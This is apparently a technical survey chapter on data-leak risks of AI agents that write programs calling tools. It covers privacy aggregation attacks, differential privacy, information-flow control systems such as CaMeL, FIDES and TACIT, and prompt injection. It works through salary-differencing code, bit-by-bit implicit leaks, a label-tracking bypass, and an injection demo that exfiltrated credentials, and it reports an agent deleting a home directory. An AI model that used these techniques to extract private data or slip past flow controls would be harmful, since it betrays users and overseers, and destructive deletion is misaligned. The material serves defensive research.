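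The size of a bulk deletion can be hard to see in the command. Willison (2025) quotes a case in which Claude Code ran `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`, which deletes the listed folders and everything in them. The first three are project folders, but the last and shortest item, `~/`, is the user's entire home directory.

Even if a bulk delete takes a visible list of ids, a program can call it repeatedly. If the host accepts at most 1,000 ids per call, a program can empty the mailbox in 12 calls. The bulk delete also achieves little if programs can still call the single-item `mail.delete` in a loop, which avoids the limit. The developer would have to block programs from calling `mail.delete` or put a budget on it. The main advantage of the list is that it lets the host, or a person who has to approve the deletion, see all of it while they can still refuse.

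A loop has one advantage over a bulk request, which is that it can be stopped partway. A monitor that detects a problem after 300 deletions can block the rest, whereas a service that has accepted a bulk request may finish it before anything can interrupt it. When a loop makes several hundred deletions a second, only software can react fast enough to stop it partway.

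## Permitted reads that together reveal more than any one of them

The harm a read-only loop can do is to disclose information. It destroys nothing, and the user may never notice that it ran. Aggregation means combining permitted reads to get information that no single read was meant to give. It can happen by volume, when a program copies a whole database one permitted record at a time, or by inference, when it works out a fact that none of the reads returned.

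### Copying a database one record at a time

Suppose a support agent has a binding, `customers.get(id)`, that returns one customer's record. The company has 80,000 customers, and support staff may look up any of them, because any of them may phone. A program that calls the binding for every id from 1 to 80,000 collects the whole customer list. Staff look up individual records every day, but the company would never give a support worker the whole list, which a competitor or fraudster could exploit.

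*SAFENLIDB* (2025), a paper on language models that turn questions into database queries, calls this "brute-force enumeration". Its example is a series of queries for the disability status of student 3, then student 4, then student 20. Each answer is sensitive on its own, so a per-call check could block it. The customer records are harder to protect because each one is harmless when seen by the person handling that customer's call.

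It is also hard to say how many reads amount to a copy. A support worker who looks up 40 customers a day makes 80,000 lookups in about eight years, and nobody would call that copying, because the worker doesn't keep the records. A program can hold all 80,000 in memory and return them together. Large numbers of reads are harmful mainly when the records end up in one place, where someone can search them or pass them on.

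### One salary from two averages

The office agent can infer one person's salary from two calls to its `staff.averageSalary` binding, one for six people and one for five of those six. Suppose the average is 60,000 for the six, who therefore earn 360,000 in total, and 58,000 for the five, who earn 290,000. The sixth person earns the difference, 70,000.

The host's minimum of five people did not help, because it applies to the size of each group, while the subtraction depends on how the two groups differ.

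A loop repeats the subtraction for everyone:

```js
async () => {
  const people = [ /* ids of all 200 employees */ ];
  const salary = {};
  for (const person of people) {
    const five = people.filter(p => p !== person).slice(0, 5);
    const avg5 = await staff.averageSalary(five);
    const avg6 = await staff.averageSalary([...five, person]);
    salary[person] = 6 * avg6 - 5 * avg5;
  }
  return salary;
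}
```

This makes 400 calls, but another program needs only 200, one per employee. It asks for the average salary of five people, then for the average of those five plus each of the other 195 in turn, which gives the 195 salaries. It finds four of the original five salaries by replacing each person in turn with someone whose salary it now knows, and gets the fifth by subtraction. Even without an attacker, a model might write such a program simply to answer a user who asks who earns the most.

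Rounding the averages helps a little. If the host rounds to the nearest thousand, the errors can total as much as 5,500, so the program could narrow the sixth salary to between 64,500 and 75,500.

A host that kept a record of earlier queries could refuse any group that differs from an earlier one by a single person, but a program can get around that too. For example, if the target has twelve colleagues in four teams of three (A, B, C and D), the program can request the average salary of four groups: A and B plus the target; C and D plus the target; A and C; and B and D. It multiplies each average by the size of the group to get the group's total pay. Adding the two totals that include the target and subtracting the other two gives twice the target's salary. Any two of these groups differ by at least seven people, so the host's check would not refuse any of the queries.

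### Trackers

Database researchers worked out the general method in the 1970s. *The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) examines databases whose users describe a group ("women in computer science") instead of listing its members. Such a database answers only if the group has at least *k* members and at most *n* − *k*, where *n* is the number of people in the database. Without the upper limit, a user could ask about everyone, then about everyone except one person, and subtract.

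The paper's example is a college with 12 people and *k* = 2. Dodd is the only female computer science professor, so the database refuses a query that matches only her. But it answers queries for the total salary of all five women ($90,000) and of the four who are not computer science professors ($75,000). Dodd earns the difference, $15,000. The description of the four women is an "individual tracker", and a questioner has to build a new one for each target.

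A "general tracker" works for everyone in the database and requires no prior knowledge of anyone. It is any group *T* with between 2*k* and *n* − 2*k* members. To learn the total *q* for a forbidden small group *C*, the questioner computes

*q*(*C* or *T*) + *q*(*C* or not *T*) − *q*(*T*) − *q*(not *T*).

The two added queries count everybody once and the members of *C* a second time. The two subtracted queries count everybody once, so only *C* remains. If *T* is the men of the college, Dodd's salary is 119 + 90 − 104 − 90 = 15 thousand dollars. All four groups are large enough for the queries to be permitted.

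Denning and colleagues proved that a general tracker exists whenever the database has at least 4*k* people who fall into at least 2*k* + 1 distinguishable classes. With a minimum group size of five, that means 20 people and 11 classes. Trackers are also easy to find, often by guessing. Raising *k* far enough to rule them out would leave the database able to answer few questions, and particular individuals might still be exposed. The researchers concluded that a database can't both give exact statistics about arbitrary groups and keep individual records completely secret.

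*Secure Databases* (1979), published in the same journal issue, explains that the access controls of the time did not help because even those that tracked where information came from kept no record of what the database had already disclosed.

The company could replace the salary binding with one that accepts only the name of a whole department, not an arbitrary group. This blocks trackers, but a salary can still be exposed when a department's membership changes. If a department of ten averages 60,000 on Friday and 61,000 on Monday, after one person joins, the newcomer earns (11 × 61,000) − (10 × 60,000) = 71,000. Steinke and Ullman (2020), in *Why Privacy Needs Composition*, give a medical example in which an employer asks a health insurer how many employees have claimed for some condition. The answer is 416 the day before someone is hired and 417 the day after. Fixed statistics can be vulnerable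 even without such a change. *DeSIA* (2025) describes an attack that infers personal attributes from a limited set of fixed statistics, and tests it on figures released by the US Census Bureau.

### Reconstruction from noisy answers

The other defense is to add random noise to the answers. If the host draws fresh noise each time, a program can ask the same question 100 times and average the answers, which cuts the typical error to a tenth. The host can prevent this by storing its first answer and repeating it.

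Dinur and Nissim (2003), in *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy*, showed that an attacker who makes many different queries can recover the data even when the answers contain some error. In their model, the database holds one secret bit, 0 or 1, for each person. A query names a set of people, and the answer is the number of 1s among them, plus or minus some error. The attacker queries many random sets, then looks for any list of bits that fits every answer to within the error. A list that is wrong about many people would almost certainly conflict with at least one answer, so a list that fits them all must be nearly right. To prevent this, the error must be at least on the order of the square root of the number of people.

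The number of queries matters as much as the noise. In *Privacy-Preserving Datamining on Vertically Partitioned Databases*, Dwork and Nissim summarize the earlier result as showing that, unless the queries are few compared with the size of the database, preventing a breach takes so much noise that the database becomes almost useless. Steinke and Ullman's rule of thumb is that an attack is probably possible once the released values far outnumber the people in the data. For a company of 200, a person typing queries might take weeks to reach that point, while a loop in an agent's program could reach it in seconds.

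### Adding up privacy loss

Differential privacy, which grew out of this work, gives a way to measure how much a series of answers discloses. A randomized way of answering is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases that differ only in one person's record, no answer is more than *e*^ε times as likely with one database as with the other. With ε = 0.1, the factor is about 1.1, so an answer gives almost no evidence about a person's salary. With ε = 5, the factor is about 148.

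Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, proves that epsilons add when answers with independent noise are combined. The probability of a series of answers is the product of their separate probabilities, so the factors that limit how much one person's data can change each probability also multiply. For example, *e*^0.5 times *e*^0.3 is *e*^0.8. This basic rule also holds when each question depends on earlier answers, as it does in a program that branches.

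Suppose all salaries at the company lie between 20,000 and 220,000, and the list of employees is public. One person's salary can change the average of all 200 employees by at most 1,000, but it can change the average of five by 40,000. With ε = 1, the standard noise has a typical size of about 1,400 for the company-wide average and about 57,000 for the average of five. The company-wide average stays useful, but the small-group averages that the binding was built to give become worthless. If ten questions share a total ε of 1, each gets 0.1, and the noise in the company-wide average rises to about 14,000.

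A budget for total epsilon limits how much information a program can get, while a budget for calls limits only how many it can make. A limit of ten calls permits the two that reveal a salary. Under an epsilon budget, the host could not answer either of them exactly, because an exact answer has no finite epsilon. However, a program could request counts from twenty separate departments and use no more of the epsilon budget than it would for one. Lecture notes hosted by OpenDP show that counts over groups with no members in common use a single ε between them, because each person affects only one answer.

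The host also has to keep a single information budget for the data across all tasks. If it reset the budget at the start of every task, thirty tasks at ε = 1 would add up to ε = 30, which guarantees practically nothing. Once the budget is used up, the host must refuse further questions or accept a weaker guarantee. Better accounting allows more queries before that happens. According to *Lecture 10* (Smith, 2025), epsilon grows only with the square root of the number of queries if the guarantee may fail with some tiny probability.

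Developers can put such a budget behind a programming interface. In *Privacy Integrated Queries*, McSherry (2009) built an interface whose guarantee covers any use of it and doesn't depend on trusting the analyst. A host needs this kind of guarantee when a model writes the program. *PIMENTO* (2026) applies the idea to database queries written by a model. Several correct queries can often answer the same question, and some need less noise than others, so the system tries to pick one that needs little.

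These methods work for statistics, but `mail.read` has to return the actual message, and adding noise would make the message useless. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent combines varied results from many tools by reasoning in ordinary language, so noise and query auditing do not carry over directly.

### Is a set of permitted reads itself permitted?

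Someone could object that none of this is a harm. On this view, an employee who is allowed to make each of these calls is allowed to make all of them. Anyone allowed to have the answers is also allowed to draw conclusions from them, so an agent that does this on the employee's behalf does nothing wrong.

Sometimes a person who is allowed to make each read is also entitled to everything the reads reveal together. People are entitled to everything in their own mailbox, however much of it they read, and a payroll manager may know every salary anyway. A per-call check in effect treats every user this way.

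Under the need-to-know principle, permission for each call does not imply permission for all of them together. The principle, familiar from the handling of secret documents, requires a reader to have both clearance and a need for the information in the work at hand. A support worker needs the record of the customer on the phone, and then of the next one, but no task in that job needs all 80,000 records. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, show that the principle is hard to apply to agents because what a task needs depends on how the agent chooses to do it. An intrusive plan may need every one of its permissions even when another plan would do the job with less access, so they propose that agents compare plans before anyone grants permissions.

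Purpose limits permit a read only for a stated use. If the company offers salary averages for planning budgets, using them to find a colleague's pay falls outside the permission, even though the calls look the same. But reads made for a proper purpose can disclose just as much. A manager who records the department's average every month for a budget report will learn the newcomer's salary without trying. Dwork notes in *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis* that statistical analysis threatens privacy even when access, flow and purpose are all controlled.

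Under contextual integrity, a theory that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004, being allowed to have each answer does not by itself entitle someone to the conclusion the answers support. Whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on the norms of its setting, which cover who receives the information, whom it is about, what kind it is and on what terms it is shared. A group's average salary and a named person's salary are different kinds of information, so norms that let an employee see the average do not cover the individual salary. But the theory gives this result only if someone applies it to the conclusion. Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, observe that every agent in a system can meet reasonable contextual expectations while their answers together violate someone's privacy.

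The objection fails for the salary binding because the company's own minimum group size has no purpose unless individual salaries are secret. The case of the customer records is less clear. No rule forbids copying the list, but the company may never have imagined that a support worker would have the patience to do it. The permission rested on an unstated assumption that copying the list would take too much effort, which is false when a program can read the records in a loop.

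### Experiments with agents

Patil and colleagues tested whether agents notice when their answers are about to complete a sensitive conclusion that no single answer reveals. They split data among several defending agents. One might know which customer ID belongs to which name, another which products each ID had bought, and a third which health conditions appear in insurance claims. An attacking agent questioned them in turn. In one case, the combined answers show that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, is monitoring himself for one. The 119 scenarios were split about evenly between sensitive conclusions and harmless ones that required combining answers in the same way. The attacker, the open model Qwen3-32B, received a correct plan in advance, so the results approximate the worst case.

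Each cell below gives the percentage of sensitive conclusions that the defenders blocked, followed by the percentage of harmless ones that they allowed.

| Defense | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| step-by-step reasoning only | 31.1 / 68.9 | 34.1 / 65.9 | 70.5 / 63.6 |
| estimating what the questioner knows and wants | 88.8 / 57.1 | 96.6 / 52.9 | 94.2 / 61.6 |
| pooling their histories and voting | 86.5 / 70.2 | 89.9 / 69.7 | 88.0 / 66.3 |

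When Qwen and Gemini defended with reasoning alone, the attacker reached sensitive conclusions exactly as often as harmless ones. Telling defenders to consider the questioner's aims led them to treat every questioner as suspect, while pooling histories let more of the harmless work continue. A record of past queries was not enough by itself. Adding one to a list of sensitive combinations raised GPT-5's blocking rate from 75.9 to 92.1 percent but lowered Qwen's from 35.8 to 29.8 percent. These models are more than a year old.

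*Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark in which a single agent does an ordinary task for a user, with no attacker involved. One such task is preparing an expense report for the user's manager. The bank statement shows a restaurant charge, the calendar shows the lunch, the contacts list the guest as a recruiter at a competitor, and the search history contains "non-compete validity". The agent could put these records together and tell the manager that the user may be looking for another job.

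Six models completed 98.0 percent of 1,000 tasks on average and disclosed the sensitive conclusion in 88.6 percent. The disclosure rate rose from 78.7 percent when the task needed two tools to 93.4 percent when it needed five. GPT-5.4 had the lowest overall rate, at 86.4 percent. The models rarely held back a conclusion that the task didn't require, but these rates don't measure how often agents leak in practice, because every task was designed so that the results it needed also contained the fragments of a secret.

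Qiao and colleagues also tested an instruction close to contextual integrity, which told four models to disclose only what suited the recipient, purpose and context. The disclosure rate fell from 89.4 to 88.0 percent with reasoning mode off, and from 81.4 to 71.4 percent with it on. Further training of Qwen3-32B worked better, lowering its disclosure rate from 78.4 to 64.8 percent on a separate set of tasks.

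*MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent's web searches reveal private facts when read together. The agent answers chains of questions that alternate between a company's private documents and the web, while an adversary model is given only the searches. Two searches about a grocer's traffic growth in 2020, followed by one that contains the figure 15 percent, suggest that the growth was 15 percent. On the 1,001-task benchmark, a small model, Qwen3-4B, leaked private facts in 34.0 percent of its test runs. Training it only to answer better raised the leak rate to 51.8 percent. Training that also penalized leaks lowered the rate to 6.5 percent, with almost the same gain in accuracy. A stronger adversary, Claude Opus 4.7, found more leaks on a sample of the tasks, but the order of the three versions by leak rate stayed the same.

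The privacy-trained model searched more often than the original, 5.1 times per chain compared with 3.8. It leaked less because its searches named the company less often (16.8 percent of the time, compared with 42.9 percent) and rarely included percentages. A limit on the number of searches would have restricted it more than the original model, which leaked more.

*Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) examined anonymized interviews with real scientists that Anthropic had published. Using only permitted web searches, ordinary models linked 6 of 24 interviews to specific scientific works, and in some cases to one person. A later study, *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026), applied the attack to all 1,250 interviews in the collection and found verifiable identifications for 53.

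### When only the program sees the records

In most of these experiments, the model read what the tools returned. When an agent writes a program to call the tools, the model may receive only a summary. Suppose a program reads all 12,000 messages, counts those that mention a late delivery, and returns 214. If the sandbox then discards the messages and the host keeps no copy, nobody has seen them, just as nobody sees the mail a virus scanner reads, and it is hard to say who has been harmed. But a runtime that logs call results, as Cloudflare's does for most calls, could hold the whole mailbox in its log.

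The arrangement can also prevent some inference, because a model can't combine fragments that it never receives. A program for the expense report could return the amounts and leave out the recruiter. This would help keep the sensitive conclusion out of the model's written reasoning as well as its final answer. Qiao and colleagues read the written reasoning of four models and found the sensitive conclusion there in 82.4 percent of runs, and in 11.0 percent it appeared only there. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends going further and giving agents only placeholders, which trusted software replaces with the real values after checking that the agent may output them.

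But a summary can also reveal a secret. The salary program could do its subtraction in the sandbox and return a single number, 70,000, and the insurer's 416 and 417 are summaries too. A cap on output size would stop a program from returning the customer list, but it wouldn't prevent either of these leaks. The host has to consider what the summary reveals about a person and what the recipient already knows.

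The harm is less clear when an agent finds private information but doesn't reveal it. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested fifteen model configurations on re-identifying people from anonymized interviews. Under privacy instructions, some configurations never named the right person, but their searches retrieved that person in up to 62 percent of transcripts. Anyone with access to the search results could have found the name. Similarly, a program can send private records in a message with `mail.send` without showing them to the model.

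## Data read through one binding and sent through another

A program that copies text from a private message into an outgoing one moves information from a source to a sink. A source is a call that brings data into the program, such as `mail.read`, and a sink is a call that shows data to someone else, such as `mail.send`. Information flows from source to sink if changing what the source returns could change what the recipient sees. The flow is harmful when the recipient should not have the information, and two permitted calls are enough to create such a flow.

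Suppose the employee asks the office agent to send the latest project terms to Dana, an outside contractor in the company directory. The agent writes this program:

```js
async () => {
  const [id] = await mail.search("project terms newest:1");
  const message = await mail.read(id);
  const body = "Hi Dana, here are the latest terms.\n" + message.text;
  await mail.send("dana@contractor.example", body);
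  return { sent: true };
}
```

The newest match is a message from the head of legal, sending the employee a confidential contract with one of Dana's competitors. The read passes its schema because the id belongs to a message in the mailbox. The send passes because Dana is in the directory and `body` is text. The model receives only `{ sent: true }`.

### Copying a value and branching on it

The program above contains an explicit flow because it copies the contract into the message. The flow would still be explicit if the program first shortened or encoded the text, since the message would still contain data computed from the contract.

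In an implicit flow, the private value decides what the program does. Suppose `price` is a number taken from the contract:

```js
if (price > 50000) {
  await mail.send("dana@contractor.example", "Please call me on Monday.");
}
```

This message contains no text from the contract, but if Dana knows how the program works, receiving it shows that the price is above 50,000, and receiving nothing shows that it isn't. One such fact may be harmless, but a loop could test the binary digits of the price one at a time and send "yes" or "no" for each. Twenty messages would be enough to reveal any whole number up to about a million. A filter that searched outgoing mail for text from the contract would miss all 20 messages.

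### The lethal trifecta

The employee's agent leaked the contract by mistake, but an attacker can cause the same flow through prompt injection. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three features that make this possible when a single agent has them all: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. The office agent has all three, because it can read the mailbox, anyone who knows the employee's address can put text there, and `mail.send` reaches outside contractors. The directory check limits who can do this, since the attacker would have to be in the directory or control the mailbox of someone who is.

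The security company PromptArmor demonstrated such an attack in 2025 on Antigravity, Google's programming environment. Willison reports that the demonstration began with an online integration guide containing instructions in one-pixel type. Google's model, Gemini, read the guide, collected credentials and code from the user's workspace, and used a browser agent to send them to a malicious site.

Removing any one of the three features would stop these attacks, but an agent that answers mail needs all three. An accidental leak like the one to Dana doesn't require untrusted content. A more selective remedy is to let the agent keep its bindings and track where the data goes.

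### Denning's lattice and noninterference

Dorothy Denning published the standard model of information flow in 1976. Every value has a label, and a relation called "may flow to" orders the labels. Any two labels have a join, the least restrictive label that both may flow to. A value computed from two others gets the join of their labels. Labels ordered this way form at least a join-semilattice, the half of a lattice needed here.

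*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which each label is the set of people who may read a value. The join of two labels is the intersection of their sets. If A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a text that combines the two. Data may flow only to labels that add no readers.

Label tracking is meant to guarantee noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer defined in 1982. For the office agent, this means that changing only the contract would not change anything Dana sees. Noninterference is a hyperproperty, meaning a property of sets of runs rather than of single runs, so label tracking enforces a stricter rule that also blocks some harmless runs.

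### Following the contract to the send

A label-tracking interpreter runs the program line by line and stores a label beside each value.

| Step | Value | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| `mail.read` returns a message | `message.text` | the employee and the head of legal |
| the program supplies a greeting | `"Hi Dana, ..."` | anyone |
| `+` combines the two | `body` | the employee and the head of legal |
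| the program calls `mail.send` | `body`, addressed to Dana | Dana is not a reader, so the host refuses |

Costa and colleagues label an email when it is read, treating its sender and recipients as its allowed readers, here the employee and the head of legal. The greeting gets the most open label because the model wrote it before the program had read any mail. Before sending the message, the host checks that every recipient is among the allowed readers of `body`. The same program would pass this check if it wrote to the head of legal instead.

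Branches need an extra label, which *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) traces to earlier work by Denning and Denning. Whether the program enters the branch `if (price > 50000)` depends on the contract, so the interpreter keeps a "program-counter label" with the readers of `price` and joins it to the label of everything the program does inside the branch. "Please call me on Monday" would be public elsewhere, but inside the branch only the employee and the head of legal may read it, so the host refuses to send it to Dana. After the branch, the program-counter label goes back to what it was.

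### CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues built this kind of tracking into an agent system, CaMeL, in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how it works. A planning model receives the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python, without seeing any untrusted data. CaMeL's interpreter runs the plan and makes the tool calls. If the plan needs, for example, a date from an email, a separate "quarantined" model reads the email and returns the date. This model can't call tools or give the planning model instructions. The interpreter labels each value with lists of its sources and readers, which CaMeL calls "capabilities". Before each tool call, a policy written as a Python function checks the arguments and their labels, then allows or denies the call.

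Keeping the planning model away from the mail stops an injected message from rewriting the plan, but the message can still affect the values that the plan passes around, so CaMeL also needs labels. Garby and colleagues also found that the separation itself can fail. When the user asked CaMeL to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, CaMeL wrote a loop with an option for each available tool, so the file's contents in effect determined which calls were made. With the policy checks turned off, attacks succeeded this way in two trials.

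They found a gap in the label tracking too. This version uses the contract:

```js
let high = true, tmp = true;
if (price > 50000) tmp = false;
if (tmp) high = false;
if (high) await mail.send("dana@contractor.example", "Please call me.");
```

If the price is above 50,000, the first branch sets `tmp` to false and labels it private. The program then skips the second branch, so `high` stays true and keeps its public label. The last branch depends only on `high`, which is labeled public, so the message goes out. If the price is lower, `high` becomes false and Dana gets no message. CaMeL misses this leak because it raises a variable's label only when an assignment runs, and here the program reveals information by skipping the assignment to `high`.

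The usual fix is to stop a program when it tries to change a public variable inside a branch on a private value. Stopping can reveal one bit about the private value, and most systems accept that leak. But when a plan fails, CaMeL retries from ordinary Python code outside its interpreter, where there are no labels. Garby and colleagues point out that an attacker could use repeated retries to extract a whole secret, one bit at a time. Their system, LLMbda, runs the retry loop inside the tracked language and has a machine-checked proof of a form of noninterference.

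### FIDES

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft designed FIDES for agents that call tools directly. In these agents, a private result would normally enter the conversation and restrict everything that follows. FIDES compares each result's label with the conversation's label. If the result's label is more restrictive, FIDES stores the result in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.

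In the contract example, the model might receive the name `#read_emails_0` in place of the text and use that name as the body of a message. FIDES restores the text and its label just before the call and checks the recipient. If the model's next step depends on the hidden text, it can send a question to a quarantined model and receive only an answer in a fixed form, such as yes or no.

FIDES tracks explicit flows but not implicit ones, so someone who sees which calls the agent makes may still learn something about the data that influenced them. Costa and colleagues considered full noninterference too restrictive for this kind of agent because it would effectively ban almost every publicly visible call after a private read.

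### Rejecting a leaking program before it runs

A compiler can find these flows without running the program. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT, a system that uses capture checking, an experimental feature of the programming language Scala 3. In Scala, a capability is a value that code must hold to do something such as write to a file or use the network. Capture checking lists, in each function's type, the capabilities the function can use. A function with an empty list is pure, meaning it can compute a result but can't send, write or print anything.

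TACIT puts private data in a wrapper called `Classified`. The agent's code can't open the wrapper, but it can use `map` to apply a pure function to the contents, and the result stays wrapped. For the office agent, this might look as follows:

```scala
val contract = readClassified("contract.txt")
contract.map(text => text.length)             // compiles
contract.map(text => mail.send(dana, text))   // rejected
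```

The function in the last line uses `mail`, so it isn't pure, and the compiler rejects the whole program before the program makes any calls. Implicit flows fail for the same reason, because the code can compare the price with 50,000 only inside a pure function, which can't send anything, and the result comes out wrapped. The skipped assignment that defeats CaMeL also fails here, because the compiler checks every branch, whether or not it would run.

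If the program prints a wrapped value, the user sees the text, but the model receives `Classified(****)`. A trusted local model can summarize the contract, but the summary is wrapped too. To let the agent mail a contract to the head of legal, the developer would have to add a send function that accepts wrapped text and checks the recipient. A program could still leak information through timing, for example by taking longer when the price is high.

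Odersky and colleagues ran 131 trials with each of two models, using both injected instructions and users who asked for secrets outright. When the data was wrapped, no secret appeared in the agent's output. Without the wrapper, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked no secrets in 98.5 percent of trials, and MiniMax M2.5 leaked none in 91.6 percent. MiniMax leaked secrets in 8 of the 11 trials in which the user's request was malicious.

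Writing Scala did little harm to the agents' performance. On τ²-bench, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 points higher than with ordinary tool calls. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of software repair tasks, MiniMax's score fell from 43.3 to 41.7 percent. At most 8 percent of the τ²-bench snippets had to be compiled more than once, even though models have seen few examples of capture checking in training.

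### Whether writing programs makes tracking easier

In a program, the contract goes from `message.text` to `body` to `mail.send` through operations with exact definitions. An interpreter can follow it at each step and can also establish that another value, such as a meeting time, does not depend on it. With direct calls, the contract enters the model's context and the model writes the next message itself. The message might quote the contract, paraphrase it or contain nothing from it, and there is no known way to determine which reliably. The safe assumption is that the message depends on everything in the context, so the tracking loop that Costa and colleagues define gives the model's output the join of all the labels in its input.

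The alternative is to guess where each argument came from. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this by combining text matching, fixed rules and a language model. On 20 real tools, its guesses were right 77.4 percent of the time, which is useful but far from a guarantee.

So the program form helps only under certain conditions, one of which is that the runtime tracks labels. An ordinary JavaScript sandbox does not, and its host can inspect only the text that the read returned and the text that the program wants to send. The host could compare the two. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes such a check, which detects registered secrets even in several common encodings. It misses secrets that the agent has paraphrased, translated or split up, and no comparison of texts would catch the message asking Dana to call.

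The model must also write the program before it sees the private data. If one program returns the contract to the model, and the model then types the contract's price into a second program, the interpreter treats the price as part of the code, and so as public as the greeting to Dana. FIDES avoids this by hiding results in variables, and TACIT by showing the model a redacted form.

The same gap appears between agents. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes how one CaMeL agent can write a value from a tool into its instructions to another agent, which reads it as plain language. The paper's extended interpreter passes such values separately from the instructions, as variables that keep their labels.

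### Labels that spread, and what they cost

The oldest complaint about label tracking is that labels only become more restrictive. If a value draws on ten messages, only people who received all ten may read it. After a long enough run, there may be no permitted recipients left.

How quickly this happens depends on what carries the label. Costa and colleagues compared FIDES with an ordinary agent loop that keeps one label for the whole conversation. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with injected attacks. The table gives the percentage of tasks that agents completed without an attack. The last row comes from Garby and colleagues, who reran CaMeL with a newer model.

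| Agent | Tasks | Label checks off | Label checks on |
|---|---|---|---|
| one label per conversation, GPT-4o | banking | 98.8 | 37.5 |
| one label per conversation, GPT-4o | Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, GPT-4o | banking | 65.0 | 52.5 |
| FIDES, GPT-4o | Slack | 63.8 | 47.6 |
| CaMeL, GPT-5.2 | banking | 66.7 | 37.5 |

Hiding results in variables made the agent worse at its tasks when the checks were off, but its performance then fell much less when the checks were turned on. FIDES also did better with a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, so some of the drop in performance depends on how well the model handles variables.

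Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, compared CaMeL with an undefended agent while testing their own defense. With Qwen3-max on AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 43.1 percent of tasks when there were no attacks, and the undefended agent completed 66.3 percent. No attack succeeded against CaMeL, while 21.2 percent succeeded against the undefended agent. On a subset of 200 cases, CaMeL took 81.7 seconds on average, 12.95 times as long as the undefended agent's 6.31 seconds.

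Li and colleagues attribute the delay to CaMeL's restricted interpreter and its repeated model calls to write code. An agent that writes programs anyway already makes some of those calls, so adding labels would probably slow it by much less than a factor of 13. The same reasoning doesn't apply to the lost tasks, because the table shows that CaMeL's completion rate fell by almost half when only the checks changed.

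Newer systems reduce task completion less. Garby and colleagues' own agent, Randori, always keeps its checks on and completed 75.0 percent of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2. The margin of error is about 19 points because there were only 16 tasks, each attempted three times. Fan and colleagues check each argument separately, so a web page can supply the body of a message but not its recipient. With the three strongest of the five models they tested, no attack succeeded and the agents completed 38.1 to 46.4 percent of AgentDojo tasks, 8 to 16 points more than CaMeL.

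TACIT let through one attack in 1,926 AgentDojo trials, but with o4-mini-high it completed a smaller share of tasks than CaMeL in all four groups. The largest gap was 29 percentage points, in the office tasks. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT completed 64.3 percent of the travel tasks, compared with 1.4 percent for CaMeL.

These figures overstate how many tasks the office developer would lose by protecting the contract. Many of the blocked AgentDojo tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, and the policies block them because an attacker might have written the file. A developer who only wanted to control who may read each message would probably lose fewer tasks. Some of the refusals are also correct. TypeGuard, a similar system in Haskell, completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks without its policies and 8 with them, and Garby and colleagues report that its developers think no secure policy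 would permit the flows in many of those tasks.

### Who may release a value

Sometimes the employee wants Dana to have the contract. The label doesn't list Dana as a reader, so somebody has to add Dana, a step known as declassification. Without this step, label tracking would block legitimate work, but if declassification is too easy, the labels offer little protection.

A user's request for "the latest terms" shouldn't count as permission to send whatever the search returns. Costa and colleagues observe that if only trusted data influenced the decision to send, the system can assume that the release was intentional. This works against injected instructions, but it would not have protected the contract, because no attacker was involved. The employee did ask the agent to send something to Dana, and the program picked the wrong message. To prevent this, the host would need the employee to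 identify the specific message.

FIDES can also release a value because it is small. A policy may let a yes-or-no answer through because it carries at most one bit. That is reasonable for a single answer, but 20 such answers can reveal the price, so a program that can ask in a loop needs a limit on the total. Costa and colleagues did not use this option in their evaluation.

Randori lets the planning model relax the label on an untrusted value by writing `endorse` into its program, which marks the value as trusted. The model does this before it has seen any outside data, and endorsement doesn't change who may read the value. Removing endorsement reduced the share of banking tasks completed with Qwen3.7-plus from 75.0 to 62.5 percent. When endorsement was available, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay whatever a text file specified, and the attacker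 had replaced the file. An explicit `endorse` at least gives a reviewer a specific line to question, unlike a gap in the tracking.

The original label can be wrong as well. If the head of legal had copied the contract to Dana by mistake, Dana would count as a reader, and the tracker would allow the agent to send it again.

### Services outside the interpreter

Data loses its label when it passes through a service that doesn't store labels. Suppose the office agent also had Cloudflare's `notes.createNote`. One program could save the contract as a note, and another could read the note a week later. Unless the notes service stored the label with the text, the host would have no record of who may read the note.

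A service can also mix data from separate calls without the host detecting it. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues, 2026) describes a malicious tool that extracts text from scanned documents. The tool receives a salary sheet in one call and keeps a copy. In a later call, it receives an invoice that it is allowed to send to an outside text-recognition service, and it adds the salary sheet to that request. Each call appears legitimate to the host because the policy allows the tool to contact that service. Meta's MCPGuard-Dynamic, a defense that restricts which destinations a tool may contact, did not stop the leak in any trial.

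Systems such as CaMeL and FIDES label a tool's reply mainly according to the current call's inputs. Aun and colleagues point out that this is correct only if the tool keeps no data from earlier calls, an assumption that fails here. In one of their tests, a tool returned data it had kept from an earlier call, and CaMeL labeled the reply public.

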